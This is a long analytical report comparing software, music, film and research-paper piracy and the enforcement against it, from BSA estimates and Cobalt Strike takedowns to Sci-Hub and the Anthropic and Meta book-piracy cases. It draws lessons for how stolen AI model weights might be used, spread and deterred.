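Small errors in these inputs can change the result a lot. If the average price was really $30, the same sales would account for 8 million programs and the rate would fall to 20%. The average price is hard to estimate because it has to cover shop prices, bulk discounts, programs that come with a new computer, and free software. IDC surveyed about 22,500 computer users in 32 countries about how many programs they had installed. For countries it had not surveyed, it used the numbers from similar countries.

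Economists have other reasons to distrust the estimates. *Untangling the Web of Relationships Between Wealth, Culture, and Global Software Piracy* calls an accurate national measure "almost impossible" and notes that the sales data come from BSA's own members, who want stronger enforcement. According to *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics*, a different consultancy produced the figures through 2002 with a different method, which assumed a standard amount of software for each of four groups of computers. A change in the rate between 2002 and 2003 could therefore reflect the new method.

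People also often misread the dollar totals as lost sales. Someone who pirates a $500 program might never have paid $500 for it. BizWest's *Software firms exaggerate costs of piracy worldwide* (1997) criticised an earlier trade association for encouraging this misreading by announcing that piracy had cost $13.1 billion in 1995. In its 2018 survey, BSA more carefully calls its total a "commercial value". *Piracy and the Legitimate Demand for Recorded Music* (Hui and Png, 2003) found that piracy did reduce CD sales, but by considerably less than the industry claimed.

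Even if the true rate were half of BSA's estimate, private use of unlicensed software would still be very common. Laws against copying evidently do not stop people from using a product they find useful when outsiders cannot see them do it.

### How a company gets caught

Software companies usually need a tip from a current or former employee, or an outside technician, to catch a business using pirated software. The informant reports it to the publisher or to BSA, which has offered American informants up to $1 million in the largest cases. Lawyers then ask the business to audit its own computers and produce receipts. If it lacks receipts for some copies, it usually negotiates a settlement in which it pays a penalty and buys the licences it needs.

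A company accused of software piracy has good reason to settle, because an American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that was wilfully copied, without proof of lost sales. A company that pirated five programs could therefore owe up to $750,000, however many computers it installed them on. Many corporate licences also let the publisher audit the customer, so a company that bought too few licences can be caught too.

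Some companies have doubted that they would be caught using unlicensed software. The Independent reported on an older survey, commissioned by Microsoft, of more than 500 people who used computers in small British businesses. Although 97% understood that each program needed a licence, 68% thought it was "not at all easy" to be caught without one.

In BSA's 2018 survey, 54% of IT managers chose lower security risks as a main benefit of using licensed software, 43% chose fewer legal problems and 19% chose less disruption from audits. They could choose several answers. Respondents knew they were supposed to approve of compliance, so these figures are weak evidence of what they actually did. The figures still suggest that legal risk is a major concern for companies, but not the only one.

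Pirated copies raise security concerns partly because they may contain malware or miss updates. In China, a malware attack hit an estimated 40,000 institutions, including Tsinghua University and the payment systems at PetroChina's petrol stations, and BSA partly blames unlicensed, unpatched software for the damage. But publishers sometimes let pirated copies receive updates. After a Windows 7 product key meant for Lenovo computers leaked in 2009, Microsoft gave Lenovo a new key but still let people with the leaked one activate Windows and receive updates, with slightly reduced features.

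Some of these methods would work against a company that secretly used stolen weights. Its engineers would know, and the developer could offer them a reward for reporting it. But a settlement would be harder to reach. A business caught with unlicensed copies of Word can buy more licences, while the developer of a closed model may not license its weights to anyone. Losing updates would also matter less, because a model on the company's own servers keeps working after its developer releases a better one, though the software around it still needs security fixes.

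### When pirates bring in buyers

Piracy can also help a product spread among paying customers. In *Software piracy*, Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995) tested this idea on monthly British sales of DOS spreadsheets and word processors from January 1987 to August 1992.

In their model, N people own a computer. Of these, X have bought a particular kind of program, Y have pirated it, and the remaining N − X − Y do not have it yet. Existing users persuade a share c of the non-users to get the program each month:

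c = (b<sub>1</sub>X + b<sub>2</sub>Y) ÷ N

Here b<sub>1</sub> measures how persuasive buyers are and b<sub>2</sub> how persuasive pirates are. A share α of the people they persuade buy the program, and the rest pirate it. Advertising and other outside influences persuade a further share a of non-users, all of whom buy. This gives two equations for each month:

new buyers = (a + αc) × (N − X − Y)

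new pirates = (1 − α)c × (N − X − Y)

The number of computer owners also grows, following a standard model in which advertising wins the first customers and word of mouth wins most of the later ones. Waters (2013), in *Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software*, gives the original estimates for the two programs:

| | Word processors | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
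| Outside influence, a | 0.0002 | 0.00069 |
| Buyers' influence, b<sub>1</sub> | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| Pirates' influence, b<sub>2</sub> | 0.135 | 0.104 |
| Share of persuaded people who buy, α | 0.144 | 0.121 |

Suppose that a million people own computers. Of these, 20,000 have bought a word processor, 120,000 have pirated one and 860,000 don't have one. In a month, existing users persuade 1.89% of those without a word processor (0.135 × 140,000 ÷ 1,000,000) to get one, or about 16,250 people. About 2,340 of them (14.4%) buy it, and about 13,910 pirate it. Advertising brings in another 170 buyers, for a total of about 2,510 buyers that month.

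Pirates make up six-sevenths of the existing users, so we can credit them with six-sevenths of the 2,340 buyers who came by word of mouth. That is about 2,010 people, or 80% of all new buyers. Using the real sales data, Givon and colleagues estimated that six out of seven users had pirated copies and that pirates had influenced more than 80% of new buyers.

This does not mean that piracy made sales five times as high. Some pirates would have bought the program if they had been unable to copy it, and they would then have recommended it as buyers. The number of pirates is also the model's estimate, since the data contain only legal sales. If sales grew for another reason, such as lower prices or better programs, the model could wrongly attribute the growth to pirates.

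Waters reanalysed the same data with a more flexible model, in which people could become more or less likely to pirate as piracy spread. For spreadsheets, he also found that pirates had helped the product spread. For word processors, his preferred version of the model suggested that piracy had only displaced legal sales. That version assumes that piracy tended to be unexpectedly low in months when legal sales were unexpectedly high.

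His result for word processors is fragile. Most estimates in his flexible model have margins of error so large that the true values could easily be zero. Another version allowed for larger errors as the market grew. It scored much better on the Akaike criterion, a standard measure of fit, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. In that version, pirates again influenced new users. The data are therefore too weak to show whether piracy helped or hurt the word-processor market.

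### Would a stolen model gain from this?

Pirates are useful to a seller only if they make other people want the same product, by recommending it or by making it the standard. Once many offices used Word or Excel, whether or not they had paid for it, other people wanted a program that could open those offices' files. In later work, Givon, Mahajan and Muller suggested that Excel may have beaten its rival Lotus 1-2-3 partly because Microsoft tolerated more piracy.

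The seller also has to turn some of this demand into sales, by offering a better version or useful support, or by credibly threatening audits. If nobody can buy the product, α is zero, so pirates recruit only more pirates and the seller gains nothing.

Compatibility matters less for language models than for office software. People can read text from any model, and a company can often switch models by changing a few settings and retesting its prompts. Fine-tuning tools, merges and software for running a particular design do give people a reason to use the same model, as they did with LLaMA. Meta could benefit from this when it released Llama 2, but NovelAI probably released its own model too late to benefit much.

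Most developers of closed models could offer former users of a stolen copy only paid online access, and some of those users would not want it because they had chosen to run the model privately. A thief would have no lawful version to sell at all. Secrecy would also slow word of mouth. People readily recommended pirated word processors to colleagues and friends, but a company that hides its use of stolen weights cannot recommend them to anyone outside. Fear of liability therefore reduces b<sub>2</sub> as well as the number of pirates.

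### Cobalt Strike and the 2023 court order

A criminal gang has no compliance department to stop it from using pirated software, and an audit would not embarrass it. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing computer security, shows what a software owner can do about such users.

Security teams use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. Its Beacon program runs on a target computer and carries out commands sent from the tester's server. Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, vets its customers, but criminals alter and share older copies. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), criminals used such copies in attacks on Costa Rica's government and Ireland's health service. Microsoft also says hackers used these copies over two years to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

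Fortra first tried to stop pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from circulating by sending copyright notices to social networks and file hosts. Bob Erdman, who leads research and development at Fortra, describes the effort in TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse*. When Fortra got two Telegram channels closed, three Twitter accounts would start sharing the files. The notices helped, but less than the company wanted.

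Microsoft then suggested targeting the servers through a civil intellectual-property lawsuit, which would be faster than a criminal case. Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about security threats, joined to show the court that the copying harmed people other than the two software companies. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed the three organisations to disrupt the criminals' servers and domain names. They could notify internet providers and national computer-emergency teams, which would help take the servers offline and cut the criminals' connection to infected computers.

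The plaintiffs did not know exactly who the criminals were and did not need to find out for the method to work. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and described the work as a continuing effort.

Microsoft linked more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries to ransomware families "associated with or deployed by" cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The link is to the families, so Microsoft may not have found a cracked copy in every attack.

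### Counting the servers taken offline

In the last week of June 2024, police forces from several countries worked with private companies to target Cobalt Strike servers. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, says it found 690 instances of the malicious software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and that 593 (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Police took down some servers themselves, and notices from police and companies prompted providers to act on others.

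The count refers to internet addresses at the end of one week. Criminals who lost a server still had the software, and the count does not measure how many there were or how many rented a new server the following week.

In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said that it and its partners had seized more than 200 domain names, and that the average time between detecting an unauthorised server and taking it down was now less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were generally under American jurisdiction.

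According to Erdman's explanation to TechTarget, the 80% refers to systems that Fortra and its partners can see running on a typical day, not to copies of the file. The count therefore excludes copies stored on a disk and servers that are hidden well enough. Fortra has not published the starting or ending number.

Faster takedowns could also explain much of the fall, even if no criminals were deterred. If criminals start 100 servers every week, cutting the time each server lasts from five weeks to one reduces the number running at any time from about 500 to about 100, or by 80%. Fortra does not say how long takedowns took in 2023, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from faster takedowns.

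Shorter-lived servers still make attacks harder, but a week or two can be enough time for one. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that in half of the 2025 intrusions that victims learned about from the attacker, often through a ransom note, the attacker had been inside the network for seven days or less.

Mandiant also offers an outside check on Fortra's claim. It found Beacon in the following shares of its investigations:

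| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 28% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Cobalt Strike's share of Mandiant's cases did fall, but it had almost halved before the court order of 2023. Criminals may have moved to other tools because security software had become better at recognising Cobalt Strike. In 2022 Google had published rules for detecting illicit versions, and Fortra had made newer versions harder to crack. The court order and the police operation may have sped up the decline, but Mandiant's figures do not show by how much, and they do not separate cracked copies from licensed ones.

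Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the offensive security tools the company detected in 2025. Its share had declined, partly because rival tools were gaining users and partly because Recorded Future had started detecting more of those tools. The company warns that such changes make comparisons between years imperfect. Erdman also says that some attackers are moving to similar tools, including open-source ones.

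### Liability at one remove

A business using unlicensed software can lose money in a lawsuit, so the threat of one can persuade it to buy licences. The same threat does little to deter a ransomware gang that already risks prison. Legal pressure affects the gang mainly through its suppliers, such as the hosting company that rents it a server or the registry that controls its domain name. Those suppliers are ordinary businesses that respond to notices and court orders for much the same reasons that other companies buy licences.

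This works only where suppliers cooperate. Erdman says most of the remaining Cobalt Strike servers are in a few countries or with a few hosting companies, which either act slowly or have enough government protection to ignore some notices.

A developer would find it harder to use this approach against criminals with stolen weights. A Cobalt Strike server has to communicate with infected computers over the internet, so investigators can look for it. Someone who runs a stolen model for their own use can block all outside connections, and a company that rents them accelerators may not know which model is running. The developer would need a tip, records from an arrest, or some other lead before it could tell that company which customer to investigate.

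Criminals who sell access to a stolen model are easier to reach because they have to advertise, take payments and answer customers' requests. The developer can pose as a customer to test the model, then send notices to the companies that host the service and process its payments.

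## Pirated music, films and research papers

Criminals who lose a Cobalt Strike server can rent another within days. The music and film industries have had similar trouble with websites that give the public pirated copies. Economists have measured what people did after courts or police closed some of these sites, so the evidence on whether users gave up, went elsewhere or started paying is better for piracy than for leaked models.

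### Napster and its successors

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers kept an index of who had which song. In February 2001, when the service had about 26 million users, a federal appeals court held that it was probably liable for their copying. Napster could not keep every infringing song out of its index, and it shut down that July.

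Many users moved to programs such as Kazaa, Morpheus and LimeWire, which spread the index across the users' own computers, so a court could no longer stop the sharing by closing one company's servers. Record companies eventually won lawsuits against the firms behind several of these programs, but LimeWire lasted until 2010. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) cites industry figures in which revenue from recorded music halved in the ten years after Napster appeared, but cautions that this alone does not prove piracy was the cause.

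From 2003, American record companies also sued individual users. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research on such measures. Well-publicised legal threats made people share fewer files, but most songs remained available. After a Swedish law made it easier to take pirates to court, music sales rose by 36% for six months, then fell back when enforcement turned out to be lax. People evidently respond to a legal risk while they believe in it, but a small number of persistent sharers can keep a file available to everyone else.

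### Megaupload, which held the files

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where people upload large files and share the links. It held about 25 petabytes, much of it pirated films, and by one estimate accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department seized its servers, and within days nobody could download anything from it.

Megaupload's closure affected every country at once, so Danaher and Smith compared countries where many people had used the site with countries where few had. In December 2011, 1.8% of American internet users visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with 16.9% in Spain. Three major studios supplied figures for their weekly digital sales and rentals in 12 countries from September 2011 to May 2012. After the closure, sales rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, as would be expected if the closure persuaded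 pirates to pay.

In the model, the closure multiplies a country's sales by

e<sup>β × m</sup>

where m is the share of internet users who had visited Megaupload and β is estimated from the data. With β at 2.5, the lowest of the preferred estimates, American sales rise by 4.6% (e<sup>2.5 × 0.018</sup> = 1.046) and Spanish sales by about 53%. Spain had a tiny digital market, so it hardly affects the total. Across all 12 countries, Danaher and Smith estimate that the studios' digital revenue was 6.5 to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been. They found no similar jump when they repeated the analysis for the same season a year later.

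The extra sales were small compared with the number of people who had used the two sites. They came to between 53,500 and 66,400 purchases and rentals a week, worth roughly $400,000 to $500,000 at the paper's average prices. The sites had about 24 million visitors in these countries in December 2011, or 360 to 450 for each extra weekly transaction. Some visitors may have bought DVDs or other studios' films, which the data don't include, but most probably found another free source or watched something else.

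Other cyberlockers also contributed to the effect. After the arrests, they stopped paying people to upload popular files or prevented users from downloading one another's uploads. The criminal case against a competitor frightened hosts that had tolerated piracy, and smaller AI hosts might react the same way if prosecutors charged a host that sold access to stolen weights.

### kino.to, which held the links

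The German site kino.to had at least 1.3 million links to films and television episodes but stored almost none of the films itself. Most of the files were on cyberlockers that other people ran. Police seized the site on 8 June 2011 and arrested its managers, six of whom later received prison sentences.

*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses records of every web page that 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain visited that year. Almost nobody outside the German-speaking countries used kino.to, so France, Italy and Britain served as the comparison group.

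Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of German visits to pirate streaming sites. Afterwards its former users made about 27% fewer visits to such sites than they otherwise would have, so most of their viewing had moved to other pirate sites. For the German sample as a whole, the fall was only 4.5%. Visits to pirate sites were lowest in the first few weeks and started rising again in the fifth, with a new site, kinoX.to, opening about four weeks after the raid. By the end of the year visits were almost back to their old level, but no single site dominated any more, which would make another raid less effective.

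The closure did not cause a general rise in visits to cinema websites, paid online services or Amazon's DVD pages. However, former kino.to users who had not known any other pirate site visited cinema websites 2.6% more. Netflix had not yet reached Germany, so users who lost access to kino.to had few convenient paid alternatives.

News coverage of the raid also increased visits to pirate sites by about 35% among Germans who read it and had never used kino.to. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named other sites or said viewers need not fear prosecution. Only 100 people in the sample fell into this group, so the exact figure is uncertain. A developer that sues over a leaked model faces the same problem, because people learn from the lawsuit that the model is available, and reporters may explain how to find it.

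### One blocked site, then many

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which served about 98% of the market, to block customers' access to certain websites, though the files stayed online. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of these orders. The first, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, the most popular pirate site at the time. The second added 19 video sites in November 2013, and the third added another 53 in November 2014.

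Danaher and colleagues compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, from three months before each round of blocks to three months after. If the blocks changed behaviour, the heavy users' behaviour should have changed most. For 2014, they had data on 24,620 individuals. For the earlier rounds, the company that tracked the users released only averages for ten groups.

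The table uses their estimates to compare someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month with someone who had never visited them.

| | May 2012, one site | November 2013, 19 sites | November 2014, 53 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to other pirate sites | 2% more to torrent sites | 13% fewer to cyberlockers, unclear for torrent sites | Fewer, but the size is uncertain |
| Visits to VPN services, which can evade blocks | 11% more | 57% more, from a very low base | No clear change |
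| Visits to paid streaming services | No lasting change | 14% more | 11% more |

The 2014 blocks increased visits to paid services by 7 to 12% among all affected users. Some people who had not visited any paid service before the blocks also appear to have subscribed to one.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between the rounds to the effort of finding a replacement. Users who lose one site often know another, but when dozens disappear together, they have to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk malware, so a paid service seems less trouble. The wider blocks may also have convinced people that the authorities were serious about piracy.

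This explanation also fits the German case, where only the links disappeared, and the Megaupload case, where the files themselves did. But improvements in paid services could account for part of the difference between the British rounds. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so a pirate who lost The Pirate Bay that May had fewer good alternatives than one who lost several sites in 2014. The increase in paid streaming after the 2013 blocks is also only marginally significant under the strictest test (p = 0.08), because there were so few groups.

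It is also doubtful that further blocks would work as well. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier analysis of the 2014 round by Smith, Danaher and Telang, suggests that the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018), an earlier version of the British paper, discloses that their research centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, but states that the funder had no control over the research. The same centre produced the Megaupload study, while the less encouraging German results came from a different group.

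### When paying became easier

The British and American studies followed people for only three or four months after a closure. Lawful services may have changed habits for longer. Aguiar and colleagues cite Dutch surveys in which music piracy fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while piracy of films and television rose from 11% to 18%. The Dutch researchers attributed the difference to how consumers saw the price and availability of lawful music and video. Music listeners in the Netherlands could already use Spotify, but there was no equally good service for video.

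Aguiar also studied Spotify directly, with the economist Joel Waldfogel. They compared how streaming, sales and piracy changed together and estimated that every 47 additional streams replaced one pirated track and every 137 replaced one paid download. Record companies therefore gave up some sales to win listeners back from piracy, but Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that streaming revenue roughly made up for the lost sales.

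Piracy can rise when a lawful service disappears. In late 2007 the television network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store. Piracy of those programmes rose, but DVD sales on Amazon did not. The former iTunes customers wanted a convenient download and did not see DVDs as a substitute.

Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets have reduced infringement more than enforcement has. But lawful supply has to stay attractive. MUSO, a company that measures piracy, counted about 130 billion visits to pirate sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024. During those years, studios moved their films and series to competing subscription services and raised prices.

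Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent of Spotify for someone tempted by stolen weights: a legal alternative to piracy. They lag behind the best closed models, much as legal film services used to get new releases late, so a stolen model would be most tempting when it could do something no open model could.

### Sci-Hub and the universities

Most academic papers appear in journals that charge for access. Sci-Hub, which the Kazakh programmer Alexandra Elbakyan started in 2011, provides them free and without permission. *Sci-Hub provides access to nearly all scholarly literature* (Himmelstein, Rodriguez Romero et al., 2018) compared the site's collection with Crossref, the main register of academic publications. In March 2017 Sci-Hub had 68.9% of the 81.6 million registered articles, and 85.1% of those in journals that charge for access. It offered more of the articles in these journals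 than the University of Pennsylvania, a wealthy research university, could give its own staff and students.

We know an unusual amount about who used Sci-Hub because Elbakyan gave its server logs to the journalist John Bohannon, who published an analysis in *Science* in April 2016. The logs covered 28 million download requests over six months. More than ten million came from China, India and Iran, but about a quarter of all requests came from the rich countries of the OECD, and some of the heaviest use seemed to be on American and European campuses.

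Many of these users could have read the papers lawfully. Bianca Kramer, a librarian at Utrecht University, checked the logged requests from Utrecht. Her library subscribed to about 60% of the papers, and another 15% were free from the publisher. Some requests would have come from people outside the university. Still, researchers apparently often used Sci-Hub because it took fewer clicks than the library's system. In a survey by *Science*, 88% of nearly 11,000 respondents saw nothing wrong with downloading pirated papers, although people who liked Sci-Hub were probably more likely to answer.

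Publishers won easily in American courts but gained little from it. In June 2017 a New York judge awarded Elsevier $15 million against Sci-Hub and other defendants, the maximum of $150,000 for each of 100 works. That November a Virginia court awarded the American Chemical Society $4.8 million at the same rate for 32 works. Sci-Hub's founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, did not defend either case and was outside the courts' reach. The Virginia order also applied to companies that helped Sci-Hub operate, and Sci-Hub soon lost several web addresses, but it moved to new ones.

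A case in India did more to change what Sci-Hub offered. Elsevier and two other publishers sued in Delhi in December 2020, and Sci-Hub largely stopped adding new papers while the case continued. In August 2025 the court ordered Indian internet providers to block the site. Sci-Hub appears to have still been online at the start of 2026, under changing addresses and with far fewer recent papers than old ones. A researcher who needs a recent paper may have to ask the author, find a free preprint or use the library.

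Despite Sci-Hub's coverage, university libraries did not adopt it as a service. A library that listed Sci-Hub in its catalogue would risk a lawsuit and endanger its contracts with publishers, while a professor who used it privately risked almost nothing. Universities still pay for subscription journals, or pay the same publishers to make articles free, although Himmelstein and colleagues thought near-universal free access might make subscription journals unsustainable. Sci-Hub may have strengthened universities' position in negotiations, since their researchers could still get papers when a contract lapsed. The University of California went without an Elsevier contract from 2019 to 2021.

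A laboratory would find it harder to hide its use of stolen weights than its use of pirated papers. Someone who reads a pirated paper can cite it normally, because the citation is the same whichever copy they read, but a paper about experiments on a stolen model has to name the model. Private use of the model for programming or drafting text, though, would be as hard to detect as a download from Sci-Hub.

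### Torrents of open models

People who worry about relying on one company to host AI models have begun sharing openly released weights through BitTorrent. *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, an unsigned summary of the discussion, links this partly to speculation about Hugging Face's future under a new owner.

Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises copies that nobody can take down. Despite its name, the site is designed for lawful models. Its list of popular models includes only those under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, and users can submit a model only if it is already on Hugging Face. Each file comes with Hugging Face's digital fingerprint, so users can check that nobody has altered it.

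In the autumn of 2026 the site advertised more than 669,000 "eligible" models, meaning models it could offer, but few people seem to be sharing them. The popular models on its front page each had between one and nine seeders, people whose computers were offering a complete copy. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had seven, although the site also showed 7.3 million downloads for it, a count that presumably comes from Hugging Face. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB download, had one.

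For now this hardly matters, because torrent software can also download the files from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed DeepSeek's model and the only seeder uploaded at 20 Mbit/s over a home connection, the first download would take about three and a half days. Torrents work well when many people keep sharing, but most people have little reason to keep sharing a huge file that they can get faster elsewhere.

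llama.garden is similar but publishes its listings through Nostr, a network of independent servers, so there is no central list to remove. Users can report that a torrent has no seeders, in the hope that someone with a copy will start sharing it. There appear to be no published figures for the size of llama.garden, or of comparable sites such as LibreAGI and Hugging Bay.

These projects are evidence that weights can be distributed without a large host, but not that stolen weights are distributed this way. Pirate Face's current rules would exclude a stolen model that Hugging Face had already removed. But it plans to let people publish models directly, and would then have to decide what to do about stolen ones. A thief does not need any of these sites, since the NovelAI and LLaMA leaks spread through ordinary torrents.

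### A film is finished, a model is not

A pirated film, song or research paper is complete as soon as someone has copied it, and almost any computer can open it. The user needs nothing more from the rights holder or from other users, so piracy could satisfy millions of people even though no respectable company helped to improve the copies.

A large model needs expensive hardware, and much of its later value comes from work that other people do publicly. Private users of a stolen model can do some of that work themselves, but each group has to repeat what an open community would do once. Unlike a film, the stolen model also becomes outdated, because next year's lawful models will probably be better.

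Blocking websites also hinders film pirates more than it would hinder people seeking a stolen model. Film pirates keep returning for something new to watch, so blocks disrupt them repeatedly, while someone who wants a particular model has to find it only once. Blocking a site doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, so the British results probably overstate what blocks could do against people who already have the weights.

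Those people still need to go back to public sites if they want other users' improvements. Removing a fine-tune from one well-known host may only send them to another, as blocking the Pirate Bay did. If the main hosts all refuse such files, users have to search unfamiliar sites for each new version and decide whether to trust it. That is a nuisance for a determined hobbyist, but a company can avoid it by downloading a lawful model.

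## AI companies' use of pirated books

Outsiders rarely learn what large companies do with illegal copies, but two lawsuits over pirated books forced Anthropic and Meta to hand over internal messages and records. Both companies had good lawyers and still downloaded whole pirate libraries to train their models. They wanted books because books are long, coherent and usually well written, which makes them better training text than most web pages.

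### Anthropic's permanent library

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three sets of downloads of books that Anthropic knew were pirated. In January or February 2021, soon after the company's founding, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, which an American court had held liable alongside Sci-Hub in 2017. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more copies from the Pirate Library Mirror.

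Anthropic could have bought books instead of pirating them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files, and hundreds of engineers had access to them.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. He emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which contractors cut up and scanned. Music publishers had sued Anthropic in October 2023, and authors had sued some of its competitors, so fear of another lawsuit may explain the change. If so, legal risk affected the company's private conduct, but only after three years,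 and not enough to make it delete the pirated books it already had.

### Meta's licensing talks

Meta first tried to license books, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But individual authors usually held the necessary rights, some publishers did not reply, and only one proposed a price.

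In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether its books were useful for training. In spring 2023, after employees had taken the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated copies. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed to it, and abandoned the licensing talks. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries. One of these was Z-Library, whose founders American prosecutors had indicted in 2022.

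The people suing Meta say it downloaded 80.6 TB from LibGen and 35.7 TB from Anna's Archive, according to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026). The total is about 80 times the size of Kimi K3's weights, so a company like Meta could easily download a leaked frontier model.

Some Meta employees had doubts. In messages that the authors filed in court, one engineer said that torrenting from a company laptop did not feel right. Infobae describes an internal log in which an employee recorded a decision to avoid torrents for one Anna's Archive download, because torrents would share the books with other people, which would not be legally acceptable. Meta used torrents for Anna's Archive anyway. An engineer wrote a script to stop Meta's computers from sharing files after a download finished, but it apparently did not stop them from sharing during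 the download.

Meta told the court that it could not name anyone who had "formally" approved the use of BitTorrent, because engineering teams had chosen it by consensus. It also said that acquiring data from Anna's Archive had gone through internal legal review. On 19 October 2026 Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to identify everyone who had made, authorised or approved the decision.

### Two rulings in one week

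Judge Alsup ruled on *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025, and Judge Chhabria ruled on *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Both judges decided whether the copying was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it.

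Both judges found that the companies' training was fair use, but for different reasons. Alsup compared it to a person who reads books and then writes new ones. Chhabria rejected a similar comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless competing books, and he thought this would often make training without permission illegal. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued presented almost no evidence of harm from such competition.

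The judges also disagreed about whether to assess the downloading of pirated books separately from the training. Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Anthropic had paid nothing for the pirated copies and kept them even after deciding not to train on them, and each one replaced a copy it could have bought. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, so if the training was fair use, the downloading was too.

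| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the books | Fair use | Fair use on the evidence presented |
| Downloading pirated copies only for training | Probably unlawful, but left open | Fair use |
| Keeping a permanent pirated library | Not fair use | Not at issue |
| Scanning printed books the company had bought | Fair use | Not at issue |
| Sharing books with other BitTorrent users | Not at issue | Left open |

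### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic was due to face trial in December 2025 over its library of pirated books, but that August it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and that rights holders had claimed about 91% of them.

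Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors comes to about $3,100 per book. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports lawyers' fees of $101.6 million, which leaves about $2,900 per book, before other costs, for authors and publishers to share.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, but many were duplicates, and only books with a timely American copyright registration qualified for the settlement. Judge Alsup had also left Books3, Anthropic's earliest download, out of the class action, so the settlement pays nothing for it.

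A jury could have awarded between $750 per work and the $150,000 maximum for wilful copying, or between about $360 million and $72 billion for 482,000 books. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* gives the potential damages as hundreds of billions of dollars, which would require a much longer list of books.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated material that the agreement covers, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. News reports of the terms mention no duty to withdraw or retrain a model, and Claude stayed on sale. The authors had little basis for demanding either, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful.

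### Four years from download to settlement

The authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, about three and a half years after Mann downloaded Books3. The company settled four years and two months after he downloaded LibGen, the earliest download the settlement covers.

Anthropic had become much richer in the meantime. On 2 September 2025 it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and that its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion. The settlement was equal to about 0.8% of the company's value, or less than four months of revenue at that rate.

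If buying and scanning each book had cost $20, the seven million copies would have cost Anthropic $140 million, more than the $124 million it raised in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Piracy gave the new company a library it could not have afforded at the time. The settlement cost more than ten times the $140 million, but by then Anthropic could easily pay. How much the pirated books contributed to Anthropic's growth is unknown.

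A similar delay would help a company using stolen weights even more. Open models might match the stolen model within a year, so the company could get most of the benefit before a court ordered it to stop.

### Cases still in court

By December 2026, more than four years after Meta first downloaded LibGen, it appeared to have paid the authors nothing. The authors can't yet appeal Chhabria's ruling on training because he wants to send the question to the appeals court together with other cases, according to *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (Weld, 2026).

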